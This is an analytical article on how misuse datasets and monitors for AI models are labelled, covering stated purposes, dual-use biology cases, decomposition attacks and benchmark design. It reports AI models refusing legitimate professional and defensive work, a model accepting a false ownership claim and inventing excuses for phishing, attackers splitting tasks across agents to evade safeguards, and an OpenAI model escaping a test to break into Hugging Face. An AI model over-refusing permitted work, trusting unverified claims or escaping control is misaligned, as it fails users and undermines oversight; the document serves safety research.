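Some users say why they are asking. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) studies how models respond to such explanations. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 queries that seem harmful but have a benign purpose, based on contexts that human annotators validated. For instance, one simulated user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later explains that the question is for a marketing course.

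The researchers wrote a checklist of the harmless information each user needed, with 18 items on average, and measured how much of it 14 models supplied under four conditions. In the first, the model saw only the query. In the second, it also saw the query's purpose. The other two used 5,970 simulated conversations with follow-up messages. The user explained the purpose in one condition, but only objected, rephrased the question or filled time in the other. The first four columns of the table give the percentage of the checklist supplied. The last column gives the percentage of conversations with at least one harmful reply, first for the query alone and then for conversations in which the user explained the purpose.

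| Model | Query only | Purpose given at once | Purpose explained later | Purpose never explained | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 7.9 → 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 4.3 → 22.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 → 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 | 24.9 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 9.4 → 65.0 |

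Every model gave more help when told the user's purpose, so the models had been withholding information they were able to give. Thirteen of the 14 gave more information when the user explained the purpose over several turns than when the user stated it with the query, though longer conversations also gave them more chances to cover the checklist. A message that explained the purpose without repeating the question raised the help in the next reply by 16.4 percentage points relative to the model's average, while one that objected to the refusal lowered it by 7.1 points.

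Harmful replies became more common in all 14 models, by between 4.3 and 55.6 percentage points. The explanations caused only part of this increase. The researchers counted the worst reply in each conversation, so longer conversations had more chances to produce a harmful one. Qwen3-Next-80B's average harm score rose from 1.5 to 3.9 out of 5 when users gave explanations and to 3.3 when they didn't. GPT-5.4's score rose from 1.4 to 2.7 with explanations and to 2.1 without them.

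All the explanations in CarryOnBench are true because the researchers gave every simulated user a benign purpose. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a clarification could hide a hostile aim, and respond by citing the human validation. That validation supports the labels in their dataset, but it doesn't help a model that receives the same sentences from a stranger, because a liar who typed them would get the same replies.

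### Should a stated purpose change the label?

If harm depends on purpose, it seems wrong to ignore what users say about theirs. Alfano and colleagues classify a dual-use technique as harmful only when someone uses it offensively or maliciously. A dataset that labelled all 398 of CarryOnBench's opening queries "harmful", whatever came later, would train a monitor to treat honest users as misusers.

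The objection is that anyone can easily write a sentence about their purpose. By Bayes' rule, an explanation is evidence of innocence only if innocent people give it more often than misusers do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of innocent people with a sensitive question explain themselves. If 60% of misusers do too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the explanation should not change the labeller's judgement. If 90% of misusers do because they expect suspicion, the ratio is 1.5 in favour of misuse, and the labeller should become slightly more suspicious. TRACE treats some claims about who the user is or why they are asking as signs of manipulation, while CarryOnBench counts the same kind of claim as a benign clarification. Each choice suits the users in its own dataset, but a monitor trained on only one of them would probably misjudge the users in the other.

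Unlike a harmless-looking message, a stated harmful purpose has a high likelihood ratio, because few people with innocent aims announce a plan to hurt someone. A labeller should therefore take it into account when judging the questions that follow. The second type of dialogue in MTMCS-Bench tests this. Looking for a stated purpose doesn't help much with decomposition attacks, though, because a user who splits up a goal to hide it is unlikely to announce it.

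Labellers can try to give unverified claims less weight, but language models don't do this reliably. In *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), models reviewed requests, such as insurance claims, that lacked one required item, such as a receipt. The models were told to decide on the verified facts, and a label marked the customer's note as "their own words, not a verified fact". They could still favour the customer's unverified claim when it came separately. Judging misuse differs from deciding on a refund, but a model that labels conversations could make the same mistake of accepting a user's story in place of missing evidence.

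A labeller can make better use of a stated purpose by checking whether the rest of the conversation fits it. Someone who says they are laying the tables has a reason to ask how many people will be eating, but not to ask who has signed Dana's birthday card. If the user asks about the card, the mismatch is evidence against their explanation, which the question alone would not have provided. But a careful spoiler would ask only what a person laying tables would ask, so the two conversations could be identical. The office could check the catering rota to see who is laying the tables, but an AI provider often has no comparable record.

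## How can a misuser's questions be told from a professional's?

Virologists and security analysts ask AI models about dangerous things as part of their jobs, so their conversations are among the hardest to tell from misuse. An AI company has some evidence besides the text, such as where users connect from, which institutions they mention and what else they do with the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, shows the limits of such evidence. Its biology chapter describes five cases in which working scientists used Anthropic's Claude models for research that could also support a biological weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

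### The five biology cases

| Research | Grounds for concern | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military institute; access through a platform that evaded regional blocks | Blocked the grant application, though Claude later helped edit related work |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Hidden location and identity; signs that the group had the virus | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
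| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Account run by a reseller; a state-associated laboratory | Allowed the grant application, which focused on weakening the virus |
| A catalogue of venom compounds for new medicines | Some compounds aimed at paralysis; state support | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Instructions to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

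All five users evaded the controls that keep people in certain regions from using Claude. A scientist in one of those regions has to evade them to use Claude at all, even to study wheat. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable dual-use potential. If these institutions are mostly in the blocked regions, as seems likely, then evasion has a likelihood ratio near 1 among the scientists who work there, so it indicates their location but little about their intent.

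Other clues concern the work itself. A military institute's involvement is a reason to look more closely, though armies also develop vaccines. Someone who keeps a toxin's name out of a progress report may be hiding a weapon or protecting an unpublished result. Anthropic also noted that the venom researchers cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design, but a conscientious scientist would cite them too. These clues also aren't independent, because a scientist at a state laboratory in a blocked region may well have a military connection, a hidden location and a duty of secrecy whatever the project is.

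The scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had used a chatbot, a label based on the user's intent would correctly have been "harmless", even though the work served a weapons programme. A labeller who goes by purpose therefore has to choose between the user's purpose and the programme's.

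An account's history sometimes shows whether a user is a misuser or a professional. In another chapter, Anthropic describes a Russia-based user who asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which looks mundane on its own. But the user also had Claude help write briefings that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. Anthropic reports no comparable statement in any of the biology cases.

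Anthropic did not need to establish intent to ban the accounts. In the venom and toxin cases, its stated reason was that the users had broken its rules on supported regions, so anyone who used those accounts as examples of biological misuse would partly be labelling users by location. Bans also cover more than the suspicious work. The poxvirus account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group that was building an armed drone swarm, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. A dataset that labelled everything in a banned account as harmful would include the work of those customers and freelancers.

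In the mosquito-borne virus case, Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports the cases and quotes Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Inglesby did not judge the scientists but spoke about the oversight of AI models in general, saying the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Outsiders could hardly check Anthropic's reading of the five cases, because the company withheld the institutions, the countries and most of the technical details. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic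 withheld them partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims.

### Why harmful and legitimate projects share their parts

Medicine often starts from something dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Doctors now treat migraine with botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon. Knowledge of how a poxvirus evades the immune system can also help both someone who wants to weaken the virus and someone who wants to keep it dangerous.

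Since the projects share methods, a labeller has to look for differences in their purpose, their setting and the way their parts combine. The venom project's catalogue would raise few questions if it covered only compounds that relieve pain. But it also contained starting points for compounds that paralyse, and the researcher had built a system that could optimise either kind. Anaesthetists routinely use drugs that paralyse muscles, though, so even seeing the whole project doesn't tell a labeller its purpose.

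Splitting a project into small requests removes most of these differences. A small piece of a project usually has more legitimate uses than the whole. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, which many honest scientists also need. Users also tend to leave out the setting, because someone who wants help with a statistical test has no reason to mention the laboratory.

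### When attackers and defenders make the same claim

Security specialists have to study attacks to stop them, so they ask many of the same questions as attackers. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, described prompt logs that malicious users had left on computers running AI coding tools, in *Keep going bro you've got this*. Most of these users got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Many claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, and others split risky work across several sessions and files. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a toolkit that divided its attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. A labeller reading one such agent's trajectory could easily mistake it for routine work.

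One user in the Talos logs was sending test emails to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first described the plan as close to phishing. When the user claimed that the addresses belonged to people who had joined the user's own website, the model reversed its judgement and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. Talos could reject the claim because it looked outside the conversation and found that the website had a documented history of harvesting contacts from people who never signed up. Another user claimed to be testing a home network while apparently controlling nearly 2,000 other people's televisions. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic tool.

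Talos set out to study malicious users, so its logs cannot show how often such claims are false. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied people for whom the claim was true. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The competition provides ground truth because the organisers know which side everyone is on.

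Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the students' prompts, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack. The models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the statements of authorisation and retried the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. So even if students mentioned authorisation mostly when the task was sensitive, that can't fully explain the difference.

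So the claim often helped Talos' attackers but counted against the students. The two studies used different models, and newer ones may treat such claims better, but neither result is surprising if a model can't check what it is told. A labeller who reads only the transcript can't check either, and needs outside evidence, such as a contract to test the system or proof of who owns it.

Even a genuine professional record may not rule out misuse. One criminal in Anthropic's threat report had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have earned bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, from both.

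### Restricting topics whatever the purpose

Because intent is hard to establish, developers also restrict some topics for everyone. Anthropic presented the ASL-3 protections introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a narrow, precautionary measure. Its biology safeguards then aimed mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. In 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects a restricted topic, it passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate users, and The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* describes the result as "a flood of false positives".

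In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the restrictions, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology should now rarely notice the classifier. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The 85% figure covers all diverted biology requests, so it doesn't show what share of those still diverted come from honest users.

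With a topic rule, annotators can decide whether a request falls under the written rules without guessing why someone is asking about a toxin. But the label then marks a restricted topic rather than misuse. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to catch dual-use requests, including those from honest scientists, and it also blocks a safety margin of requests that Anthropic considers very likely benign. A monitor trained on these labels as if they marked misuse would learn to flag virologists' ordinary work as misuse.

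Topic rules also miss whatever falls outside the topic. The classifier let the venom and toxin projects through because it was built to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new compounds. It allowed the poxvirus application partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm if nobody can reliably identify the user's intent.

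### Who bears the cost of each mistake

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both kinds of mistake with 542 biology questions. They hold that a model should refuse the 398 dangerous questions when a member of the public asks them, and should always answer the other 144, which are benign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, the highest rate among 52 models, but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% and answered 78.7%. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign questions, but many of these models also answered most of the dangerous ones.

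Most of the benign questions that the two Claude models refused were in subjects that border on dangerous ones. These refusals therefore mainly affect specialists in those subjects, including people who work on preventing outbreaks. How much they are affected also depends on which company's model they use. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein design tasks and found outright refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They point out that in an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step stops the whole process.

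A refusal can delay a security team's response to an attack. Talos' *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece, describes what happened in July 2026 after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to an open-weight model delayed the company's response. Most organisations would find that switch harder, because hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business.

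When a safeguard misses real misuse, the harm falls on victims who have no say in where the developer sets the threshold. In biology that harm could be catastrophic, which is why Anthropic accepted so many false alarms. But one company's refusal may not prevent the harm. The most permissive model in BioTIER answered 379 of the 398 questions it should have refused, and the platform in the mosquito-borne virus case used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Marshall and colleagues checked only whether an answer contained the requested information, not whether it was correct or complete, so a refusal by a stronger model could still leave a misuser with worse help.

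A developer can sometimes reduce one kind of mistake without much increasing the other. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and July 2026. Between the two tests, its refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the benign ones changed by at most about two percentage points.

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the developer does next. A scientist whose question goes to a weaker model gets a somewhat worse answer, while one whose account is closed may lose months of work. Weak evidence can therefore be enough to justify diverting a request but not banning its sender. To choose between diverting and banning, a developer needs to know how sure the labeller was, which a dataset that records only "harmful" or "harmless" leaves out.

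### Vetting professionals

Developers are trying to reduce the burden on researchers by checking who they are in advance. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, after considering their biosafety and security controls. Applicants for the tier in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must describe their organisation and what they plan to do.

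OpenAI also offers a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to approved users only. It has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate application route for academic laboratories at US universities. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its powerful Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants, according to its announcement *Expanding support for scientists*.

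Vetting gives a labeller information about the user that the conversation may not contain. If a dataset records whether the provider had verified the user, two identical conversations can have different labels for a reason that a monitor can learn. BioTIER already allows for this, since 149 of its 398 restricted questions concern dual-use research that a model should refuse to discuss with the public but could discuss with a verified scientist.

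However, verifying someone's profession doesn't show what they intend to do. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and the bird flu researcher had what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. They would probably have passed a check on qualifications alone. Misusers can also borrow or steal access, and several in the threat report did so through resellers and stolen keys. Anthropic therefore argues that providers must also keep enough data to notice misuse after granting access. The platform in the mosquito-borne virus case had hidden its traffic behind a service that kept no data.

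Vetting also leaves some honest people out. An independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them, and a scientist in a blocked region can't qualify for Claude even if their work is harmless.

### Do experts agree on what is dual-use?

Topic rules and vetting schemes both depend on someone deciding which requests are dual-use. For the BioTIER benchmark, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and each question needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. That makes the labels more trustworthy than one person's opinion. But the reviewers may have dropped or reworded questions they disagreed on, so we can't tell from the finished benchmark how often experts disagree.

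Weidener and colleagues labelled prompts using official lists instead of expert judgement. Their benchmark has 47 sets of three prompts, and the prompts in each set share a design task but have different target proteins. In one version the target is an ordinary human protein, in another it comes from a hazardous organism, and in the "dual-use" version it is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Anyone can reproduce these labels, but they are based only on the target, not on what the user wants to do to it. For example, one dual-use prompt requests a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and someone designing an antidote might start with the same request.

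The researchers describe their prompts as legitimate research, yet they score models on how well their refusals distinguish between the tiers of risk. Grok 4.20 ranked first on this measure but only seventh by how often it refused. A biologist working on antidotes might consider some of those refusals mistakes.

Most of the 52 models answered every question on one topic that BioTIER's specialists placed in their highest-risk group. Marshall and colleagues consider this a blind spot in the safeguards. They may be right, but the refusal rates are also consistent with some developers having thought the topic less dangerous than the specialists did.

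Berlin and Swanda's annotators often disagreed even about undisguised crime, so biologists probably don't agree on every dual-use request. To measure their agreement, researchers would need several specialists to label the same requests independently. They would also need to publish the labels made before any discussion, including labels for requests the specialists later dropped.

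## How do public benchmarks of multi-turn attacks get their labels?

Researchers who build benchmarks of misuse split across several requests usually start from a goal that somebody already forbids. They have a person or a model write requests that lead to that goal, then label every request "harmful" because of the goal it was written for. They rarely ask anyone to read the finished conversations and decide which ones are harmful.

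In the office example, a researcher would start from "find out about the party", obtain the questions about the food and the directors, and mark both as harmful. Nobody has to read the questions, so labelling takes little work, and any two researchers who follow the method will agree. It also avoids the mistake of judging one message at a time and calling the whole attack harmless.

The method works only if the goal is harmful and the requests serve it. A small model that splits up a task may produce requests that are irrelevant to the goal, and the method labels these harmful too. When researchers label single messages and train a monitor on them, each message must also contain some evidence of the goal. A question about Friday's catering contains none, so unless the dataset also includes innocent examples of the same question, the monitor learns to treat asking about catering as misuse.

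The effect on test scores is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *s* of the pieces marked harmful look exactly like the harmless questions in the test set, and an ideal monitor recognises all the rest. It always ranks a recognisable piece above a harmless question, and it can only guess about the others, so its AUC is

(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × ½ = 1 − *s*/2.

If half the pieces look innocent, the ideal monitor scores 0.75, and training cannot improve that. This limit is much less severe for labels on whole conversations. If an attacker sends five pieces and each independently has a 50% chance of being recognisable, at least one is recognisable 97% of the time, and the best possible score rises to 0.98.

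### A label based on a refusal

Brown and colleagues describe in full how they built *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD), the dataset behind their detection results. They wanted questions that a strong safety-trained model refuses, that a strong model without safety training can answer, and that a weak model without safeguards can't answer. The two requirements about which models can answer make it possible to measure misuse uplift, and only the refusal requirement relates to harm.

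GPT-4.1 wrote the candidates by turning multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous questions on the same topics. Three filters then removed nearly all of them:

| Filter | A question stays if | Biology questions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4,800 |
| Answerable | Three strong models give the same answer | 4,042 |
| Harmful | A safety-trained Claude Sonnet model refuses it | 1,227 |
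| Difficult | Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The paper's appendix gives a different starting figure, 7,500 candidates in rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. These rounds left 57 questions, and the researchers dropped seven that closely resembled others. Both accounts end with 50 questions. The pipeline also produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

The refusal filter removed 70% of the questions that reached it, all of which GPT-4.1 had written when asked for an unsafe question. Labelling them all unsafe because of that request would have been wrong most of the time by Claude's standard, so it was worth checking the goals before passing on their labels.

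To test monitors, Brown and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to split the BSD questions and the original WMDP questions into pieces. They labelled the pieces of BSD questions unsafe and the pieces of WMDP questions safe. "Unsafe" therefore means that a safety-trained model refused the parent question, and "safe" means that such models answer it. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions.

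Anyone with access to the same models can repeat this test, but using other models would change the labels. When Brown and colleagues asked models the 50 BSD questions directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.7% and o3-mini 77.7%. If the test had used o3-mini, most of these questions would have counted as harmless. Refusals can also be mistaken. In the BioTIER tests, a later Claude Sonnet model refused nearly a quarter of the questions that specialists considered benign.

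The label "harmless" also depends on the study. Glukhov and colleagues took their examples of forbidden knowledge from WMDP, so a piece of the same question could count as a leak in their study, while flagging it could count as a false alarm in BSD.

BSD has no criteria for the pieces themselves, whereas Kothamasu and colleagues require every step to be benign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of BSD's pieces and GPT-5 only 48%, so many pieces evidently weren't harmless enough for those models to answer. The set probably ranges from openly suspicious questions to ordinary ones, all with the same label.

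That makes the detection scores hard to interpret. Even after training on a fifth of the data, Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of only 0.76 on the pieces. By the formula above, that would be the best possible score if 48% of the pieces looked exactly like pieces of WMDP questions. Nobody has measured that share, so we can't tell how much the score could improve with better training.

The 0.76 could also be too high. If the researchers split the data by prompt rather than by question, the monitor trained on some pieces of a question and was tested on others. With only 50 parent questions, it could have learned to recognise their subjects. The second round of generation also covered ten topics missing from the questions collected until then, and it supplied 26 of the 57 survivors. Some harmful pieces may therefore have been identifiable by topic alone.

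Brown and colleagues built simulated users from the same material for the tests on account histories. A harmless user's history contains between 10 and 400 harmless prompts. A harmful user's history also includes pieces of BSD questions, mixed in at a chosen rate. The monitor reads up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts together. The label on a user is easier to defend than the labels on the pieces, because a harmful user did send parts of refused questions, regardless of how each part looks.

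But these simulated users differ from real ones. The paper describes each history as a random sample of prompts, so a harmful user isn't pursuing one project as the fake job applicants were, and a monitor that looks for related requests would have little to detect. Ordinary customers also don't send 400 messages containing fragments of a hazardous-knowledge test, so the false alarms on simulated harmless users don't indicate how many real customers the monitor would flag.

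Brown and colleagues offer only controlled access to the full set because the questions concern dangerous biology and cybersecurity. They had looked for safer material, but found no difficult maths questions or standard jailbreak tasks that were both hard enough and reliably refused. Restricting access is sensible, but it means most outsiders can't read the 50 questions and decide whether they agree with Claude.

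### Who writes the conversations

Researchers who want more realistic attacks can ask people to write them. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) introduced MHJ, a set of 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations in which human red-teamers, people who attack a model to test it, tried to get past its defences. The label comes from the red-teamer's task, but it is probably right in most cases even by the text alone, because someone attempting a jailbreak usually has to ask for the forbidden thing eventually. For the same reason, MHJ is a collection of multi-turn attacks in general and may not contain any decomposition attacks.

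Before publishing MHJ, the researchers removed the models' replies and any conversation that might contain sensitive information. The public set is therefore probably milder than what the red-teamers produced. It also can't be labelled under definitions of "harmful" that depend on what the user learned or how much the model helped, because annotators would need the replies to judge either.

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, filled in the missing replies by having Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the MHJ prompts. Their method stops a conversation once a suspicion score crosses a threshold, so they needed complete conversations to set and test the threshold. But a red-teamer had chosen each message after reading the original model's previous reply. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, distinguish evaluation on fixed transcripts from interactive evaluation, where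 each input depends on the model's previous answer. MHJ began as interactive conversations and became a fixed list of prompts. If Gemini refuses where the original model complied, the user's next message may thank it for help it never gave. A label that was right for the original conversation may then be wrong for the new one, at least if the label depends on what the user obtained.

Models can also write both sides of the conversation. *SafeDialBench* (2025) used several language models to generate its dialogues and added human annotation and expert review. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* reports, based on a public database, that 45% of AI safety benchmarks contain model-written tests, and warns that poorly checked tests can make developers overconfident. Models also wrote much of later multi-turn attack sets, such as MultiBreak.

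Zhang and colleagues produced four sets this way. One model, the attacker, received a harmful objective and wrote the user's messages, labelling each as benign or malicious. Another model answered and labelled its own replies as compliant or not. Because the attacker had the objective when it labelled its messages, its labels contain information about purpose that no annotator could recover from the text. But the instructions required the last message to be an attack and fixed its label in advance, so the attacker had to label that message malicious even if what it wrote was harmless.

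To check the labels, three people reviewed 10% of the attack conversations from three of the sets, including one built on MHJ. They agreed with the models' labels 95.5% of the time, and all three gave the same verdict on 90.4% of the turns. These are good figures, but the reviewers were checking existing labels, and people tend to accept an answer they are shown. The figures are also not corrected for chance agreement. The reviewers did not check the harmless conversations.

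*Conf-Guard*'s mathematical guarantee depends on these labels. A developer picks a percentage, and the method sets its threshold to stop at least that share of attacks before the first turn labelled malicious, provided new attacks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If the labels are placed too late in the conversations, the method can satisfy the guarantee and still stop attacks too late.

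A third approach is to plan the attack first and then generate the text. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) did this for CSTM-Bench, which covers attacks spread over many separate sessions with an AI agent. Each attack scenario follows a hand-written plan that assigns a part to each session, and a language model writes each session without seeing the others. The plan determines which messages belong to the attack. These make up 109 of roughly 1,200 messages, or about four per scenario, and the rest are ordinary work.

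CSTM-Bench has a clearer standard of harm than BSD. Azarafrooz wrote seven short policies for typical agents, such as a customer-support assistant and a financial adviser, and an attack is anything that breaks that agent's policy. The customer-support agent must never run code, while an agent that manages deployments may act within its written procedures, so the same request can be a violation in one scenario and routine in another. An annotator who disagrees with a label can read the policy and argue from it. That is harder when the label comes from a model's refusal, since the model may have given no reason.

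The plan alone doesn't keep an attack from being detected in a single session. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the sessions one by one as an LLM judge, it flagged all 26 attack scenarios. It also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless ones, so some of the 26 detections may have been luck. In a harder version of the benchmark, the same judge missed 12 of the 26 attacks. Only those 12 meet the benchmark's own standard for an attack that no single session reveals, and a different model or set of instructions might catch some of them. The harder version keeps the original labels, although the wording of some attack sessions changed.

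### Harmless conversations for comparison

A benchmark also needs benign controls, which are harmless conversations that test for false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything catches every attack. The choice of controls affects the result as much as the choice of attacks. If the attacks are about toxins and the controls are about holiday plans, even a crude keyword filter will score very well.

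Azarafrooz uses two classes of control, with 14 scenarios in each, and reports them separately. The ordinary class contains routine work for each of the seven agents. The attack-shaped class contains work that follows the policy but is spread over sessions in a way that resembles an attack, such as a long series of approvals followed by another request. The table gives the number wrongly flagged by three monitors, all using the same Claude model.

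| What the monitor reads | Ordinary | Attack-shaped | Both classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 12 of 28 |
| All sessions in order | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 28 |
| The 50 messages ranked most significant | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 28 |

The monitor that reads everything in order flagged none of the ordinary controls but half of the benign scenarios that looked like attacks. Testing it only on the ordinary controls would not have revealed these false alarms. A combined rate of 25% would also hide the difference between the two classes, and it would change if the benchmark contained them in different proportions.

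The counts are too small for precise comparisons, as Azarafrooz acknowledges. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 27% to 73% for 7 of 14, and 8% to 48% for 3 of 14. Even 0 of 14 is compatible with a true rate of 20%.

Benign controls can also be mislabelled. Azarafrooz designed six patterns for benign sessions that resemble attacks, but discarded four because an audit found that they led the model to write sessions that broke the agent's policy. If those sessions had stayed in, a monitor would have scored lower for flagging them correctly. Padding caused a similar problem. CSTM-Bench surrounds short messages with realistic filler, and filler full of program code would look like a violation to a monitor guarding a customer-support agent. The benchmark therefore takes its filler from the agent's own field. It also pads both harmless messages and attacks, so that a monitor can't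 use padding to identify attacks.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, go further and match each control to an attack. They start from a harmful task for an AI agent and have a model produce three relatives that keep the topic, the tools and the general workflow. The four versions differ in whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. Suppose the office assistant could also send emails and change bookings:

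| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Send the room calendar to a colleague | Send the room calendar to an address that turns out to be outside the company |
| Looks risky | Cancel every booking on Friday, as the building manager has ordered because of a burst pipe | Cancel every booking on Friday to annoy the directors |

A monitor that reacts only to alarming wording would flag the bottom row. It would have 100% recall and a 0% false-positive rate on a benchmark with only the routine permitted tasks and the risky-looking forbidden ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of all four versions, its recall and false-positive rate would both be 50%, which is no better than guessing.

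Yang and colleagues used 1,000 such families, or 4,000 tasks, to test agents. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted tasks. Without the permitted tasks, it would have seemed nearly perfect. An agent might also fail a task because it isn't capable enough, but the matched versions need similar skills. For 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure within a pair was handling the forbidden version correctly but failing the permitted one.

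The labels here depend on facts in the scenario, such as who owns the address, which the agent can discover as it works. Human reviewers found the intended contrast between permitted and forbidden versions in 98.0% of the families they checked. People and the scoring model agreed within one point on 91.0% of the helpfulness scores, but this is weaker evidence for the automatic scoring of the agents' trajectories than it looks, because the scale has only four values, from 0 to 3, and the pass mark is 2. A 1 from a person and a 2 from the model count as agreement, even though only the 2 is a pass.

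This kind of matching works when the forbidden version contains a forbidden action. A decomposition attack may not contain one, so its matched control could be identical to it word for word. The control can then at least be used to show that a monitor can't separate the two.

### Recognising the source instead of the harm

Benchmarks often take their harmful and harmless conversations from different sources. Suppose red-teamers wrote every harmful conversation in a training set and ordinary users wrote every harmless one. A monitor could then do equally well in training by learning to detect harm or by learning to recognise red-teamers, who may write longer messages, spell better or prefer certain subjects. If it correctly identifies 95% of the writers in each group, it will have 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on a test set built the same way. It may still miss someone misusing the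 model who writes like an ordinary user.

Wording can reveal the label even when a single author writes every example. *The AI Safety Illusion* argues that safety datasets overuse "triggering cues", words and phrases with openly negative associations, and reports that models that had seemed reasonably safe failed once these cues were removed. The tests measured how models respond to harmful requests, but a monitor trained on such data could learn to rely on the same cues and would then do badly on decomposition attacks.

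*Conf-Guard* contains the clearest comparison of sources. Zhang and colleagues used test sets written entirely by models, and also combined the MHJ attacks with harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. GPT-4.1, acting as the monitor, wrongly stopped none of the 208 harmless conversations in each model-written set, but about 13% of those from WildChat (12 of 89 in one test). A developer who tested it only on model-written conversations would have expected almost no false alarms.

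Some of the false alarms may be correct. Zhang and colleagues selected only benign conversations from WildChat, but real users wrote them and nobody recorded why. If one of those users was splitting up a harmful task, the conversation would have been counted as benign.

Other monitors let the researchers choose a threshold. The table gives the percentage of attacks that four of these monitors missed when the threshold was set to stop 5% of harmless conversations. In all three sets, the model that answered the attacker had instructions to comply.

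| Monitor | Written by Gemini models | Written by GPT models | MHJ and WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.0 | 3.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 21.2 | 9.6 | 56.2 |
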